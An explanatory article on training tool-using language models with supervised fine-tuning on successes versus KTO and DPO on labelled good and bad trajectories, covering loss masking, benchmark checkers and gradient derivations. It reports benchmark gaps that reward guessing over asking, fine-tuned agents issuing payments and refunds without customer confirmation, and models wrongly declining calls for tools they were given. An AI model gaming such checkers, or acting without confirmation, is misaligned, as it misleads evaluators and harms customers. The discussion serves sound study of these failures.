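# Training language models on good and bad examples versus successful examples alone

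## Tool-use trajectories and two ways to learn from them

A large language model produces text and cannot look up or change a flight reservation on its own. Developers therefore give it tools, which are programs that run when the model writes a request in a set format and return a result for the model to read. To make a model better at using tools, a developer can set it many tasks, let it try each one several times and check which attempts worked. The developer can then discard the failed attempts and train the model further on the rest, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successes. Alternatively, the developer can keep the failures, label them as bad, and use a training method that pushes the model away from outputs with that label. Two widely used methods of this kind are Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

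Failed attempts take as much effort to collect as successful ones, so discarding them is wasteful if the model can learn something from them that it cannot learn from successes.

### Tokens, function calls and trajectories

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks the next token from that distribution. The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Training changes the model's weights to raise some of these probabilities, and because the probabilities at any one point add up to one, others have to fall.

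A function call is also text. In the prompt, the developer describes each available function and the arguments it takes. The model writes a function's name and values for its arguments, and a separate program runs the function. In a typical test item on Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has a function called calc_binomial_probability, and the right answer is to call it with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6. The model has to choose the function and fill in the three numbers, but it doesn't have to calculate the odds.

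Most useful tasks take more than one tool call, and people often leave out something the model needs. *ToolMind Technical Report* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the weather in Beijing without saying when. The model has to ask and wait for the reply before making the call. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's messages and calls and everything the user and the tools returned.

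A customer writes to an airline's agent asking to move a flight to 22 May, but does not give a booking reference. Here are three attempts at the task.

- Attempt A: the model asks for the reference and the customer supplies it. The model looks up the reservation, searches for flights on 22 May, and calls the update function with the reference, the flight number and the date. The booking moves to the right day.
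- Attempt B: the model asks for the reference, then makes the same lookup and the same search, both correct. In the third call it writes 21 May. The flight also runs that day, so the database accepts the change and returns an ordinary confirmation.
- Attempt C: the model does not ask. It makes up a reference, the lookup returns an error, and the model tells the customer that no such booking exists.

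### Which tokens enter the loss

Several authors write a trajectory. In attempt A the customer wrote some of the tokens, the airline's database wrote the list of flights, and the model wrote the rest. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour the developer wants. In SFT the loss adds up, over the target tokens, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each one. A developer wants the model to learn to write the search, and has no use for a model that writes the database's reply. So each token's term gets a mask:

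loss = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the t-th token of the trajectory, and mₜ is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if it came from the user, the system prompt or a tool.

The masked tokens stay in the model's context. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents on physics problems, separates the loss mask from the attention mask, which controls what the model can read. In attempt A, the model can still read the flight list, and its next call depends on it, but the model gets no training signal for predicting the list.

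*AgentMath* (2025) justifies the mask on the grounds that a model that writes code would otherwise memorise the interpreter's outputs. *FaithEyes* (2026) says the model should learn to produce code and answers, not to predict what the environment will return. In the flight example, a model trained on the database's replies would also get practice at making up plausible reservations, which is close to what goes wrong in attempt C.

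Developers can also mask the model's own mistakes. Some *FaithEyes* training examples contain a deliberately wrong first call followed by a correct one, and the loss covers only the second, so that the model does not learn to make the mistake first. Because a successful attempt can still contain bad steps, Yang and colleagues run a language-model judge over each turn of trajectories that have already passed a check as a whole, and mask the turns it rejects. Masking a token only keeps the model from being trained to produce it, and does not lower the token's probability.

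### What each kind of training does with the three attempts

| Attempt | SFT on successes | Training on good and bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct change | Raises the probability of what the model wrote | Pushes the same way |
| B, wrong date | Discards the attempt, correct calls included | Pushes against the whole attempt, or against the third call alone if each step has its own label |
| C, invented reference | Discards the attempt | Pushes against the invented lookup and the false answer that follows |

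Imitation is less one-sided than it looks in the middle column, because SFT on successes also makes both errors less likely. Suppose that, where the day goes in the third call, the model gives "22" a probability of 0.90 and "21" a probability of 0.06. Imitating attempt A raises the probability of "22", which leaves less for "21". In the same way, imitating A's opening question leaves less probability for C's invented lookup.

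Imitating attempt A's exact wording lowers the probability of the invented reference, but it also lowers the probability of the many other acceptable ways to ask for the reference. The clearest reason to use failures is that a bad label on attempt C singles out the invented reference.

Attempt B is harder to learn from because it shares its question, lookup and search with attempt A. If the label covers the whole attempt, the bad label on B discourages the same steps that the good label on A encourages. Labeling single steps avoids this, but then somebody has to find the step that went wrong. *TriPhysBench* uses DPO, which compares a better and a worse output for the same prompt, and masks the part the two trajectories share, so that only the part after they diverge affects training.

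### How benchmarks score tool use

Both methods require knowing which attempts were good. A program usually decides this, often with the same kind of check that public benchmarks use, so weaknesses in the check also affect the labels.

The standard test for a single call is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Its checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which contains the function name and a value for each argument, and compares these with the accepted answers. One wrong value fails the call, so B's third call scores zero. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer rule to rank responses for training data. A response scores zero if it has the wrong number of calls or repeats one, and otherwise scores the share of arguments that match. B's third call would score two thirds under that rule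 because the reference and flight number are right, which seems generous when the seat is on the wrong day. Strict matching can also reject correct calls, and *Switchcraft* (2026) lists some that fail the BFCL matcher.

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page lists V4 as the current version, with a software release from March 2026. Its 800 multi-turn items use simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and travel booking. Many different sequences of calls can reach the same result, so the checker evaluates outcomes. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the checker from a reading of its code. After each user turn, the checker compares two copies of the simulated service, one that ran the model's calls and one that ran a reference solution. The turn passes if the two copies have the same visible state and every result returned by the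 reference calls also appears among the model's results so far. Extra calls are not penalized and order does not matter, but every turn has to pass. Attempt B fails because its booking is for the wrong date.

Attempt C shows a gap in the scoring. In half of the 800 items, one turn lacks a function or a piece of information, and the model should ask for it. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scorer skips this turn because the reference solution has no calls there. The user is a fixed script that supplies what is missing on the next turn, whatever the model did. A guess can therefore lower the score only through changes that persist, and a failed lookup changes nothing. If the model in attempt C used the real reference once it arrived, the item would pass. But a careful model that stops to confirm the date before making the change fails the item, because that turn contains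 no call.

Liu and Han added one line to the input of gpt-5.4 telling it to act and not to ask. On the items with a missing value, the model then tried a state-changing call on 22.8% of incomplete turns, up from 11.4%, and its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. A developer who used the official verdicts as training labels would mark some guesses as good examples.

τ-bench gets closer to a real conversation. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, have a second language model play the customer from a hidden instruction, so a question from the agent gets an answer. The agent also has a policy document to follow. At the end a program compares the database with the state that the correct changes would have produced, and checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task required. Both conditions must hold, and the result is one or zero. Attempt A passes, B leaves the wrong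 date and fails, and C fails because the booking never moved. But this check does not see everything either. Had the model in attempt C recovered from the error, asked for the reference and finished the job, it would have passed, since a lookup changes nothing in the database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem: an agent can earn full reward after acting without the customer's confirmation, against the policy.

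The benchmark has changed twice since. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. It also reports the simulated customer's error rate, which was 40% in the older retail domain, with 12% critical errors, and 16% in telecom, with 6% critical errors. The current version is τ³-bench, which Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released on March 18, 2026. It has 375 tasks, including those in a new banking domain, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to the older tasks.

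Those corrections changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Cao (2026) in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, so airline scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable. Some of the old tasks had no single right answer. For example, the policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but does not address cancelling it and booking another. Some agents cancelled and rebooked, while others refused. Both choices were reasonable, but the answer key accepted only one. GPT-5 succeeded 32.1% of the time on the seven tasks that Cao identified as ambiguous, compared with 64.5% on the rest.

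A wrong verdict of this kind affects the two training methods differently. If the checker fails a defensible attempt, SFT on successes loses one example, while training that also uses failed attempts pushes the model away from acceptable behaviour. If the checker passes a bad attempt, both methods reinforce the mistake. Wrong verdicts are not rare. Liu and Han cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards by Bhat and colleagues (2026), which put disagreement between scorers and human reviewers at 18.5%.

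### Ten steps in a row

On a test of single calls, a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 97% of the time look much alike. Over a long task they do not. If a task needs ten steps, each step fails independently of the others, and one mistake fails the task, the chance of success is the per-step rate to the tenth power:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

A difference of two percentage points in step accuracy becomes a difference of about 14 points in task success. To finish nine tasks in ten, the model would need to get almost 99% of its steps right.

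Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because a model can notice a wrong date in the confirmation and fix it, and one early misreading can spoil several later steps. Success on repeated attempts also depends on the task. Yao and colleagues report a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed (the more familiar pass@k needs only one success). In their tests, gpt-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, all eight attempts would have succeeded about 2% of the time. They actually did so about 25% of the time, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly always and others rarely.

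If each step has a 95% chance of being right, about 40% of ten-step attempts fail. If the model carries on to the end regardless, roughly 79% of those failures contain exactly one wrong step out of ten. Most failures would then look like attempt B, whether SFT on successes discards them or a bad label on the whole trajectory trains the model against them.

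## Fine-tuning on successful trajectories only

To fine-tune on successes, a developer samples several attempts at each task, keeps those that pass a check and trains the model to imitate them. The developer can stop there or repeat the cycle with the newly trained model. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, whether the attempts come from the model being trained or from a stronger one.

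*ActICL* (2026) trains each model on about 4,000 of its own runs, keeping only those that made valid tool calls, stayed within resource limits and produced a fully correct answer. *Marathoner* (2026) uses runs from a teacher model, Kimi K3, which attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. About a quarter of these runs, between 13,078 and 14,159 per program, passed every unit test and became training data.

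The loss is the masked one from the previous section, averaged over the attempts that passed. Let y be a trajectory, θ the model's weights, and log p_θ(y) the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in y that the model wrote. If K of N attempts pass, then

L(θ) = −(1/K) · Σ log p_θ(y), summed over the K passes

### The same update as a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training changes the weights so that the expected reward J(θ) rises. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the expected reward is just the success rate. A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise it fastest. Summing over all possible trajectories,

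J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) · R(y)

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) · R(y) · ∇log p_θ(y)

The second line follows because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. The probability of a trajectory also includes factors for the tokens that the tools and the user return, but the model's weights do not affect those factors, so they drop out of the gradient. The mask removes these same tokens.

Nobody can sum over all trajectories, so REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, averages over N attempts that the current model has just made. Failed attempts have R = 0 and contribute nothing:

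(1/N) · Σ Rᵢ · ∇log p_θ(yᵢ) = (K/N) · (1/K) · Σ ∇log p_θ(y) over the passes = −(K/N) · ∇L(θ)

This is the SFT update multiplied by the share of attempts that passed. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the identity in this form, and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026) prove the same result. A failed attempt only increases N, which shortens the step without changing its direction. If every attempt fails, neither method changes the model.

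The identity depends on the rewards being exactly 1 and 0. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. A failed attempt then has a negative weight, so training lowers its probability.

It also depends on the attempts coming from the current model. Developers usually take many training steps on one batch of successes, and only the first is a policy-gradient step. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains that the later steps move the model towards a fixed target, which is the distribution of successful attempts from the model that generated the batch. Letting that older model retry each task until it passed would give the same distribution.

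The identity holds less closely when the successes come from a teacher model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) treats imitating an expert's answer as a policy gradient whose reward is one divided by the probability that the model gives that answer. An answer the model would write once in a thousand attempts therefore gets a weight of 1,000.

### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens over those later steps. Let p₀ be the model that made the attempts and ρ its success rate. Since the attempts came from p₀, the expected reward of the trained model is an average over p₀'s attempts, with each one reweighted by a ratio:

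J(θ) = average over p₀'s attempts of [p_θ(y)/p₀(y)] · R(y)

For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Applying this to the ratio gives

J(θ) ≥ ρ · (1 + average over p₀'s successes of log[p_θ(y)/p₀(y)])

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average of log p_θ(y) over the successes, which is −L(θ). Minimising the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. Qin and Springenberg present this as a known result from older work on robot control that deserves more attention from people who train language models.

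At the start of training the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the lower bound and the true value both equal ρ. As the models diverge, the bound falls below the true value. The gap is largest when the trained model has almost stopped producing a trajectory that once succeeded, because the logarithm of a ratio near zero is a very large negative number. The SFT loss therefore heavily penalises a model for no longer producing any behaviour that appears among the successes, even a bad one that happened to work.

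Qin and Springenberg show this with two levers. The right lever always pays 1, and the left lever pays 1 half of the time. The data come from a player who picks at random. After the failures are gone, the data contain two right pulls for every left pull, so the trained model pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average. Always pulling right would earn 1. Working out both sides of the inequality for this game shows why training stops where it does:

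| Chance of pulling right | True expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.11 |

The bound peaks at two thirds and falls from there, although the true reward keeps rising.

Fine-tuning only on successful trajectories can teach a tool-using agent unreliable shortcuts. Suppose a model sometimes changes a booking without confirming the date, and this turns out right half of the time. The lucky cases pass the check and become training examples, but filtering out the failures removes the information about how often the shortcut goes wrong.

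Repeating the cycle recovers much of this information. In the lever game, each round of sampling and filtering removes half of the remaining left pulls, so the odds of pulling right double: 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1. After five rounds, the model pulls right 97% of the time without having trained on a failure. Discarding failures does the most harm when a developer samples once and trains for a long time on the successes.

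Qin and Springenberg get a similar effect without new samples by giving each success a weight that grows as the model comes to favour it. In the lever game, this version learns to pull right every time. They also tested it on 1,000 curated solutions to hard problems. The weighted version scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and ordinary SFT scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. The weights were approximate because Qin and Springenberg had no access to the model that wrote the solutions. They warn that unrestricted weights can grow too large or concentrate training on a few examples, so in practice they clip them.

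### Stability, format and new behaviour

The SFT loss cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the model gives every target token a probability of 1. A loss that decreases as an output becomes less likely has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists the lower bound and the speed at which a model learns to copy its targets as the advantages of removing failed attempts. The drawback is that training keeps the model close to the one that made the attempts, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new attempts.

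SFT also teaches format quickly. A model learns little from its attempts if its calls are malformed, because the program cannot run them. *T²PO* (2026) therefore begins with one pass of fine-tuning on the model's own high-scoring runs, so that the model produces valid actions when reinforcement learning starts. Too much of this fine-tuning weakened the model's reasoning and hindered the later training.

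SFT on examples from a teacher or written solutions can also teach behaviour that the model would almost never produce by itself. SFT on the model's own successes cannot, because they contain only what it already does some of the time.

### What the filter throws away

Hard tasks supply few successful trajectories. If a model solves one task 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, eight attempts at each give about seven successes on the easy task and 0.4 on the hard one. About two thirds of tasks as hard as the second would produce no training examples, so most of the training is on tasks the model can already do.

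Developers respond by making more attempts where successes are rare. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, sets the number of attempts for each task according to how often the model succeeds at it. *WEFT* (2026) splits a long job into smaller tasks and checks each one. When a task fails, it restores the conversation and the database to their state before that task and retries only that task. If a job has five parts, each with a 70% chance of success, allowing one retry per part raises the chance of a complete successful trajectory from 17% to 62%.

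Failed attempts also contain useful work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) studied about 25,000 attempts by a software agent to fix bugs, 61% of which failed. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on different selections of these attempts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. The model resolved 7.0% of the issues before fine-tuning and 30.9% after training on 5,000 successes. Adding 5,000 failures, imitated in the same way, lowered this to 28.5%, so filtering out failures helped only modestly. Training on 5,000 failures alone also gave 28.5%, averaged over three training runs, which is most of the improvement that successes gave. Successful attempts can also include bad steps, and a judge model marked 4.1% of their steps as harmful.

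Discarding failures also means that training never singles out a wrong action. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token. Imitation raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. In the flight example, where "22" has probability 0.90 and "21" has 0.06, imitating "22" raises its score by 0.10 units, lowers the score of "21" by 0.06, and lowers the scores of all other tokens by a total of 0.04. The wrong date's score falls only because that date was already fairly likely, and the score of a harmless alternative with the same probability would fall just as much. As the probability of "22" approaches 1, the decrease for "21" approaches zero.

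The fine-tuning examples also cover only situations that arose in successful attempts. In other situations, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from those examples.

### When no function fits

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found a gap of this kind in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They built a simulated office in which a model uses 18 tools to manage email, meetings and tasks. A program generates each task along with a correct solution, so the training trajectories are guaranteed to succeed and do not come from the model's own attempts. They combined 5,976 of these with about 15,000 filtered trajectories from public tool-use datasets. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by training a small set of added weights.

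The model's success rate on new office tasks of the same types rose from 53% to 99%. On BFCL, which uses different tools, accuracy on the basic multi-turn items rose from 26.0% to 35.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 3.5 to 15.5 points). Accuracy across all multi-turn items rose from 21.9% to 26.6%. On items that withhold a required value, it rose from 15.5% to 22.5%. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute this gain partly to the model asking for the missing value. That explanation is doubtful because Liu and Han found that the BFCL scorer skips the turn in which the model should ask.

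BFCL also has 240 prompts for which none of the offered functions is suitable, so the model should call none. The original model correctly made no call on 213 of them (88.8%), and the fine-tuned model on 180 (75.0%). The fine-tuned model tended to pick the function nearest in topic. For example, it called a tool for the internal rate of return when asked for an external one, and it passed "Lion" to a gene-variant lookup as the variant's identifier when asked for a lion's dominant genetic trait.

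The cause was in the training data, where every public trajectory contained a call. An earlier version of the data also included several hundred public trajectories in which the assistant says that it lacks a suitable tool. The model trained on that version answered 374 of 400 simple BFCL prompts without a call, often saying that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. It still scored 99.4% on office tasks, so tests on those tasks did not reveal the problem. Kovalenko and Redchych removed the refusals, which fixed the problem but also removed the examples of declining for good reason.

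They then tried two ways of adding examples of declining back into the training data. In one, they removed the necessary tool from 10% of the office training tasks, so that the only right answer was to say what was missing. In the other, they paired 1,500 public requests with tools on the same topic that could not do the job. They used the original model's refusals as the targets. To see what else changed, they tested each model on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools never appear in training.

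| Training data | Declined, out of 240 | Shop tasks solved | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 213 | 74.4% | 7 |
| Clean successes | 180 | 82.6% | 24 |
| With declines when the tool is missing | 180 | 77.9% | 42 |
| With declines when a similar tool does not fit | 215 | 73.9% | 64 |

Training examples with a missing tool did not help on these prompts, where a plausible tool is always available. On a larger set of BFCL prompts written by users, the model declined less often than before. The examples did help when the model was asked to reply to someone who had never written, raising the share of cases it handled correctly from 19% to 58%.

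Examples with a similar but unsuitable tool restored the original level. In the shop, however, the model now often paid or refunded without asking, and unconfirmed actions rose from 7 to 64. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between calling a suitable tool and declining an unsuitable one led the model to skip the step in between, which is to ask for confirmation. In both cases the model learned to respond to the specific cue in the examples, and a habit they did not train became weaker. Each of these models comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the rise in unconfirmed actions is large.

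The effect of the same data also depended on the starting point in other small models. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 81.2% to 35.4% on prompts with no suitable function. Phi-4-mini, which had never produced a call that BFCL's parser could read, rose from 0% to 74.5% on single-turn items. When Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the original Phi-4-mini with a more lenient parser, it reached 24.7%, so about a third of the gain came from formatting and the rest from better calls.

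### Better answers with as many calls

A model can also call a suitable tool that it does not need. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which some tasks are easy enough to answer directly, such as 20 + 20, and others are practically impossible without a tool. As a baseline for their own method, they fine-tuned three models on 900 tasks. They first had each model answer without tools. If the answer was right, they used it as the training target. If it was wrong, they ran the model again with tools and trained on the full trajectory. Each model's training data therefore depended on which tasks it could answer without tools.

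| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 91.0% | 2,709 | 2,211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 91.3% | 2,118 | 2,140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 81.7% | 3,708 | 3,777 |

Call counts are totals over 2,250 test tasks. Accuracy rose by two to three points on every model, but only the smallest model made fewer calls. Even with more data (6,000 examples), Qwen3-4B made 0.998 calls per task, slightly more than the 0.941 it made before any training, and its accuracy was 90.0%.

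The models' internal activations already contained information about whether a tool was needed. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from Qwen3-4B's activations before it wrote anything. Starting the response with a sentence that matched the prediction cut tool calls by 38%, while accuracy fell by less than one point, to 88.5%. SFT may not have achieved this because the choice to call a tool or answer directly takes up only the first few tokens of a response, while the loss counts every token the model wrote. Sun and colleagues say that a stronger training objective might still succeed. They did not try labelling needless calls as bad.

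## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization: learning from single good and bad labels

SFT on successes alone discards the failures, which show which actions were wrong and how often a risky habit leads to failure. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on both successes and failures, and needs only a good or bad label for each example. It is easiest to explain by starting from DPO, which has many of the same parts.

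### Log-ratios and the DPO loss

Both methods usually begin with a model that has already been through SFT. The developer freezes a copy, which becomes the reference model, and goes on training the original. For a prompt x and an output y, the log-ratio measures how far training has moved that output's probability:

r(x, y) = log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

The log-ratio is about 0.69 for an output that has become twice as likely and about −0.69 for one that has become half as likely. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so small changes to each token produce a large log-ratio in a long output. If each of 500 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the log-ratio of the whole output is about 10.

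DPO takes a better output y_w and a worse output y_l for the same prompt. Its loss is

−log σ(β · [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant, often 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios and falls as that gap widens. It can therefore fall even while the better output becomes less likely (discussed in the next section).

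Pairs are awkward to collect for a tool-using model, because a program labels each attempt separately and DPO needs a success and a failure on the same task. On a hard task every attempt may fail, and then DPO, like SFT, can't use the failures. On an easy task every attempt may succeed, which also leaves no pair. If the model solves a task 90% of the time, eight attempts will all succeed 43% of the time.

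### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss that scores each output by itself. Where DPO compares an output with its partner, KTO compares it with a reference point, z₀. It then assigns the output a value v:

desirable output: v = λ_D · σ(β · (r − z₀))

undesirable output: v = λ_U · σ(β · (z₀ − r))

The loss is the average of λ − v over the examples, where λ is λ_D for desirable outputs and λ_U for undesirable ones. These weights set how much each kind of example counts, and both are 1 by default. The loss is low for a desirable output when its log-ratio is far above the reference point, and for an undesirable output when it is far below.

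In theory, the reference point is the average log-ratio of the outputs the model would currently write for the prompt. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Computing it would require sampling new outputs throughout training, which is slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the output of the next example, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the log-ratios in a batch of four are 3, −1, 5 and 1, the reference point for all four examples is 2.

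The mismatch is deliberate. People or programs often chose the labelled outputs for being clearly good or bad, so the outputs' log-ratios on their own prompts tend to be extreme. The estimate is still biased, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, and it requires an extra pass through the model. If the developer has already run SFT on the same desirable examples, the estimate soon approaches zero, so the developer can fix it at zero and skip the extra pass.

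The reference point, z₀, is meant to stop training from raising the probability of a good output merely by making every output of that kind more likely. When that happens, z₀ rises too, and the output gains little value. But training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z₀ affects only how strongly each example counts, not whether the example's probability is pushed up or down.

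### What KTO takes from prospect theory

The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and their sensitivity fades as the outcome moves away from it. Their value function is

v = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and v = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α for losses

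In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25, so a typical person felt a loss more than twice as strongly as a gain of the same size.

KTO replaces money with the log-ratio and keeps the reference point and the fading sensitivity. The power function made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function, which has a similar S shape. A larger β makes the curve flatten sooner. Ethayarajh and colleagues also left out the part of the theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities, reasoning that people never see a language model's full distribution.

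KTO keeps little of loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. Prospect theory applies λ to any loss, whereas KTO has two weights that depend on the example's label and are equal by default. The settings that worked best for Ethayarajh and colleagues usually gave desirable examples slightly more total weight, the reverse of loss aversion. They concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text. The useful part of prospect theory for KTO is the S-shaped curve, whose effect can be seen in the gradient.

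### How strongly each example counts

Let s = σ(β · (r − z₀)). For a desirable output the loss is λ_D · (1 − s). For an undesirable one it is λ_U · s, because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u). The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), so the two gradients are

desirable: −λ_D · β · s(1 − s) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)

undesirable: +λ_U · β · s(1 − s) · ∇log p_θ(y | x)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of desirable outputs and lowers that of undesirable ones. The size of the push depends on β · s(1 − s), which peaks where s is one half and shrinks towards zero on both sides. With β = 0.1, a reference point of 2 and weights of 1:

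| Label | Log-ratio | s | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +10 | 0.69 | 0.021 |
| Bad | −2 | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| Bad | −30 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Bad | +50 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The largest possible weight is 0.025. A bad output at −30 has already become far less likely, and further training on it has little effect. The loss on any one example stays between 0 and λ, so it cannot fall without limit. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, so that the weight no longer shrank, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell from 52.6% with standard KTO to 6.1%.

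The bad output at +50 also gets almost no push, although the model has moved strongly towards it. The push depends on how far the output's probability has changed since training began, not on how common the error is. At the start the two models are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every example gets the full 0.025, including a mistake the model makes nine times in ten. An error loses its push this way only if the rest of the training raises its probability in spite of the label. This could happen to attempt B in the flight example, because training on attempt A raises the probability of the steps that the two attempts share. As B's log-ratio rises, its bad label has less effect on the wrong date at the end.

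### Wrong labels and stubborn errors

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that ignoring such examples can be an advantage, because an output whose log-ratio keeps moving against its label may be mislabelled. If a checker marks a correct booking as bad but passes most similar bookings, training on those that passed raises the log-ratio of the mislabelled one, which reduces its influence on training.

DPO instead gives more weight to a pair the more strongly the model favors the output labeled worse. The weight is β times one minus σ of the scaled gap. With β = 0.1, a pair whose worse output leads by 50 before scaling gets a weight of 0.099, and a pair in the right order by the same margin gets 0.001. If a pair's label is wrong, DPO therefore gives it the most weight when the model strongly favors the output that is actually better.

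Experiments with deliberately reversed labels show that wrong labels hurt DPO. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a judge model compared models trained with DPO on partly reversed labels against models trained on clean ones. The models trained on noisy labels won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of labels were reversed and 34.5% when 30% were. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that DPO was among the methods most sensitive to reversed labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a DPO variant that gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily changed by small changes to the model. Wrong labels were more common among those pairs, and the variant lost accuracy more gradually as noise increased. These results support giving suspicious examples less weight, but they come from paired data and do not show that KTO's particular curve is the right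 way to do it.

The protection also depends on the rest of the data being labelled correctly. If a checker regularly passes guessed arguments, many guesses get a good label. KTO cannot detect this kind of mistake, because the log-ratios of those guesses then rise in agreement with their labels.

The same curve can also give almost no weight to the examples a developer most wants the model to learn from. A desirable output whose log-ratio has fallen to −50 may be a mislabelled failure, or it may be the only correct solution to an unusual task. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can underfit complicated data for this reason, and suggest a smaller β and more passes over the data. With β = 0.01, the bad output at +50 gets 94% of the maximum weight, compared with about 3% at β = 0.1. The smaller β also lets the model drift further from the reference model.

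A label on a whole output can be partly wrong even if the checker is reliable, as with attempt B, which is mostly correct. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this for programs by adding feedback on individual functions to the usual KTO label on the complete answer. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, where they trained a model to imitate one user's writing and treated other users' writing as bad examples. Much of that writing was good, so they estimated how much the two groups overlapped and subtracted a matching share of the penalty. Their version did better than the usual methods on five writing tasks. The same correction looks well suited to failed trajectories with many correct steps.

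### What the failure rate adds

KTO can also learn from how often a behaviour fails. Suppose an output earns a good label a fraction q of the time. Its good and bad copies have the same s, so their combined push is

β · s(1 − s) · [q · λ_D − (1 − q) · λ_U]

With equal weights on good and bad labels, training favours an output if it succeeds more than half of the time. In the lever game from the previous section, the right lever always succeeds and the left lever succeeds half of the time. The good and bad labels on the left lever cancel, while every label on the right lever makes the model more likely to pull it. A model trained with KTO would therefore end up pulling the right lever every time, whereas the model trained with SFT on the same data pulled it two thirds of the time.

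Equal weights do not always work so well. If the left lever paid out 80% of the time, its good and bad labels together would still push its probability up, and KTO with β = 0.1 would settle at pulling right about 62% of the time, compared with 56% for SFT.

Reweighting fixes this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5

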